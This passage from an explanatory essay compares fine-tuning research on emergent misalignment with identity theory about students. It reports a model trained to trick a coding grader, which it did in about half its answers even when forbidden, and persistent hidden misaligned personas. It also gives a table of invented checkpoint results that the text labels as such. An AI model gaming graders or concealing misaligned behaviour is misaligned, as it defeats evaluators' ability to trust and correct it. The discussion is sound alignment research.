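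A little more training can restore the Assistant persona's behaviour, at least on standard tests. After training on insecure code had made GPT-4o misaligned, Wang and colleagues trained it on secure code for 35 steps of four examples each, and misaligned answers fell to 0.1%. Training it instead on good health advice for the same number of steps reduced them to 0.5%, but that model was still more likely to write insecure code.

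Dubiński and colleagues tried a much longer treatment of 10,000 ordinary conversations. Misaligned answers almost disappeared from the usual test but still made up 0.41% of answers when the prompt asked for Python formatting. That is only about ten of 2,400 answers, from three trained models that each answered eight questions 100 times. These few answers show that some trace remained, but the mixed-data experiments are much stronger evidence that a persona can stay hidden.

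Whether a stronger starting persona resists change may depend on the training method. Wang and colleagues compared normal models with versions that had no safety training. When they supplied bad answers for the models to copy, both versions became about equally misaligned. When they rewarded o3-mini for bad answers it had produced itself, the version without safety training became substantially more misaligned. Starting behaviour may matter more in this case because the trainer has fewer bad answers to reward if the model rarely gives them.

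People are more like the rewarded models in this respect, because others respond to their actions. In the science panel, students with a highly salient scientist identity were more likely to keep their plans to work in science, perhaps because they kept acting in ways that others confirmed. But safety training is not the same as a salient Assistant persona, and Wang and colleagues did not measure how salient that persona was beforehand.

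A model can also learn to cheat during training even if it never cheated before. Zhao and colleagues rewarded Qwen3-4B for solving coding problems with a grader that it could trick. The model had never used the trick before training, but afterwards it did so in about half of its answers, and in 54% even when the instructions forbade it. When the researchers added a penalty for departing from the model's original default replies, the rate stayed at or below 0.2%, and the model kept most of its improvement at coding. The closest human counterpart to the model trained with this penalty is perhaps a student who starts college but goes home every weekend.

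### Differences from a change of company

Friends' influence on students is hard to measure because students choose their friends. Researchers choose a model's training examples, so they can train one copy on insecure code and an identical copy on secure code, then attribute any systematic difference to the data. No student panel has a comparison this clean. Part of the problem returns when training rewards a model's own answers, because what the model learns then depends on the answers it happens to give.

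Fine-tuning also trains a model directly toward a target, whereas a university does not correct Maya each time she fails to mention that she is a student. If a developer trains a model on Ruth's replies and it then sounds like Ruth, the training has worked as intended. The informative changes for a comparison with identity theory are those the training examples did not demonstrate, such as when a model that learned about car repairs then recommended a bank robbery.

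Finally, a trained persona doesn't depend on people continuing to treat the model as that character. So even if fine-tuning clearly reordered a model's personas, this would support only the idea that experience can change the order of identities, not the idea that relationships maintain that order.

### Ranking personas at successive checkpoints

Developers can save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints, and question each one, much as researchers survey students in successive waves. No published study appears to have used this method to rank a broad set of personas. Costa and Vicente recommend tracking their own measures throughout fine-tuning and comparing the results with those from harmless controls, which would be a step towards such a ranking.

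In such a test, researchers would ask every checkpoint the same varied questions, each in a new conversation with no opening instruction. Judges who did not know which checkpoint they were reading would assign each reply to one of a fixed list of personas, or mark it as unclear. The share of replies for each persona would be its salience. Invented results might look like this:

| Persona | Before training | Halfway | End of harmful training | After later harmless training |
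|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 96.0% | 89.0% | 68.0% | 95.0% |
| Sarcastic adviser | 1.5% | 3.0% | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| Coach | 1.0% | 0.8% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Villain | 0.3% | 4.0% | 14.0% | 1.2% |
| Unclear | 1.2% | 3.2% | 9.5% | 1.5% |

The Assistant stays first throughout, while the villain rises from last to second. Later training restores most of the original shares, but the villain still ranks above the coach. A study that measured only how often the model was misaligned would probably report a near-complete recovery and miss the change in order.

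That last difference would be hard to establish. Researchers would need about 9,000 independent replies to be reasonably confident that 1.2% was really more than 0.9%. They would also have to repeat the training several times, because a single run may be unusual, and train a copy on harmless data for the same number of steps. Questioning one checkpoint twice would show how often personas appear to swap ranks by chance.

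To help distinguish a new order of personas from the other kinds of change, researchers could rate the Assistant's replies for traits such as recklessness, which would show whether that persona had changed while keeping its place. They could also ask some questions in the style of the training data and others in an unrelated style, to see whether a new persona depended on a cue. Recording persona features at each checkpoint could help too, since these may change before the model's answers do. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the toxic persona feature rose when 5% of the training data was bad, even though the models still gave no misaligned answers on the test.

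Early checkpoints might predict later ones. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) compared how often a persona appeared in the subject it was trained on and in other subjects. After the researchers converted both rates to positions on a normal curve, the results often fell on a straight line. For example, on a hypothetical line with slope 0.8 and intercept −1, a persona that appears in 50% of replies within its subject would appear in 16% elsewhere, and one that appears in 90% would appear in 51% elsewhere. A persona could therefore seem confined to its subject for much of training and then spread quickly. The slope was steeper when training changed only the model's earlier layers, so researchers would have to estimate the line separately for each training method.
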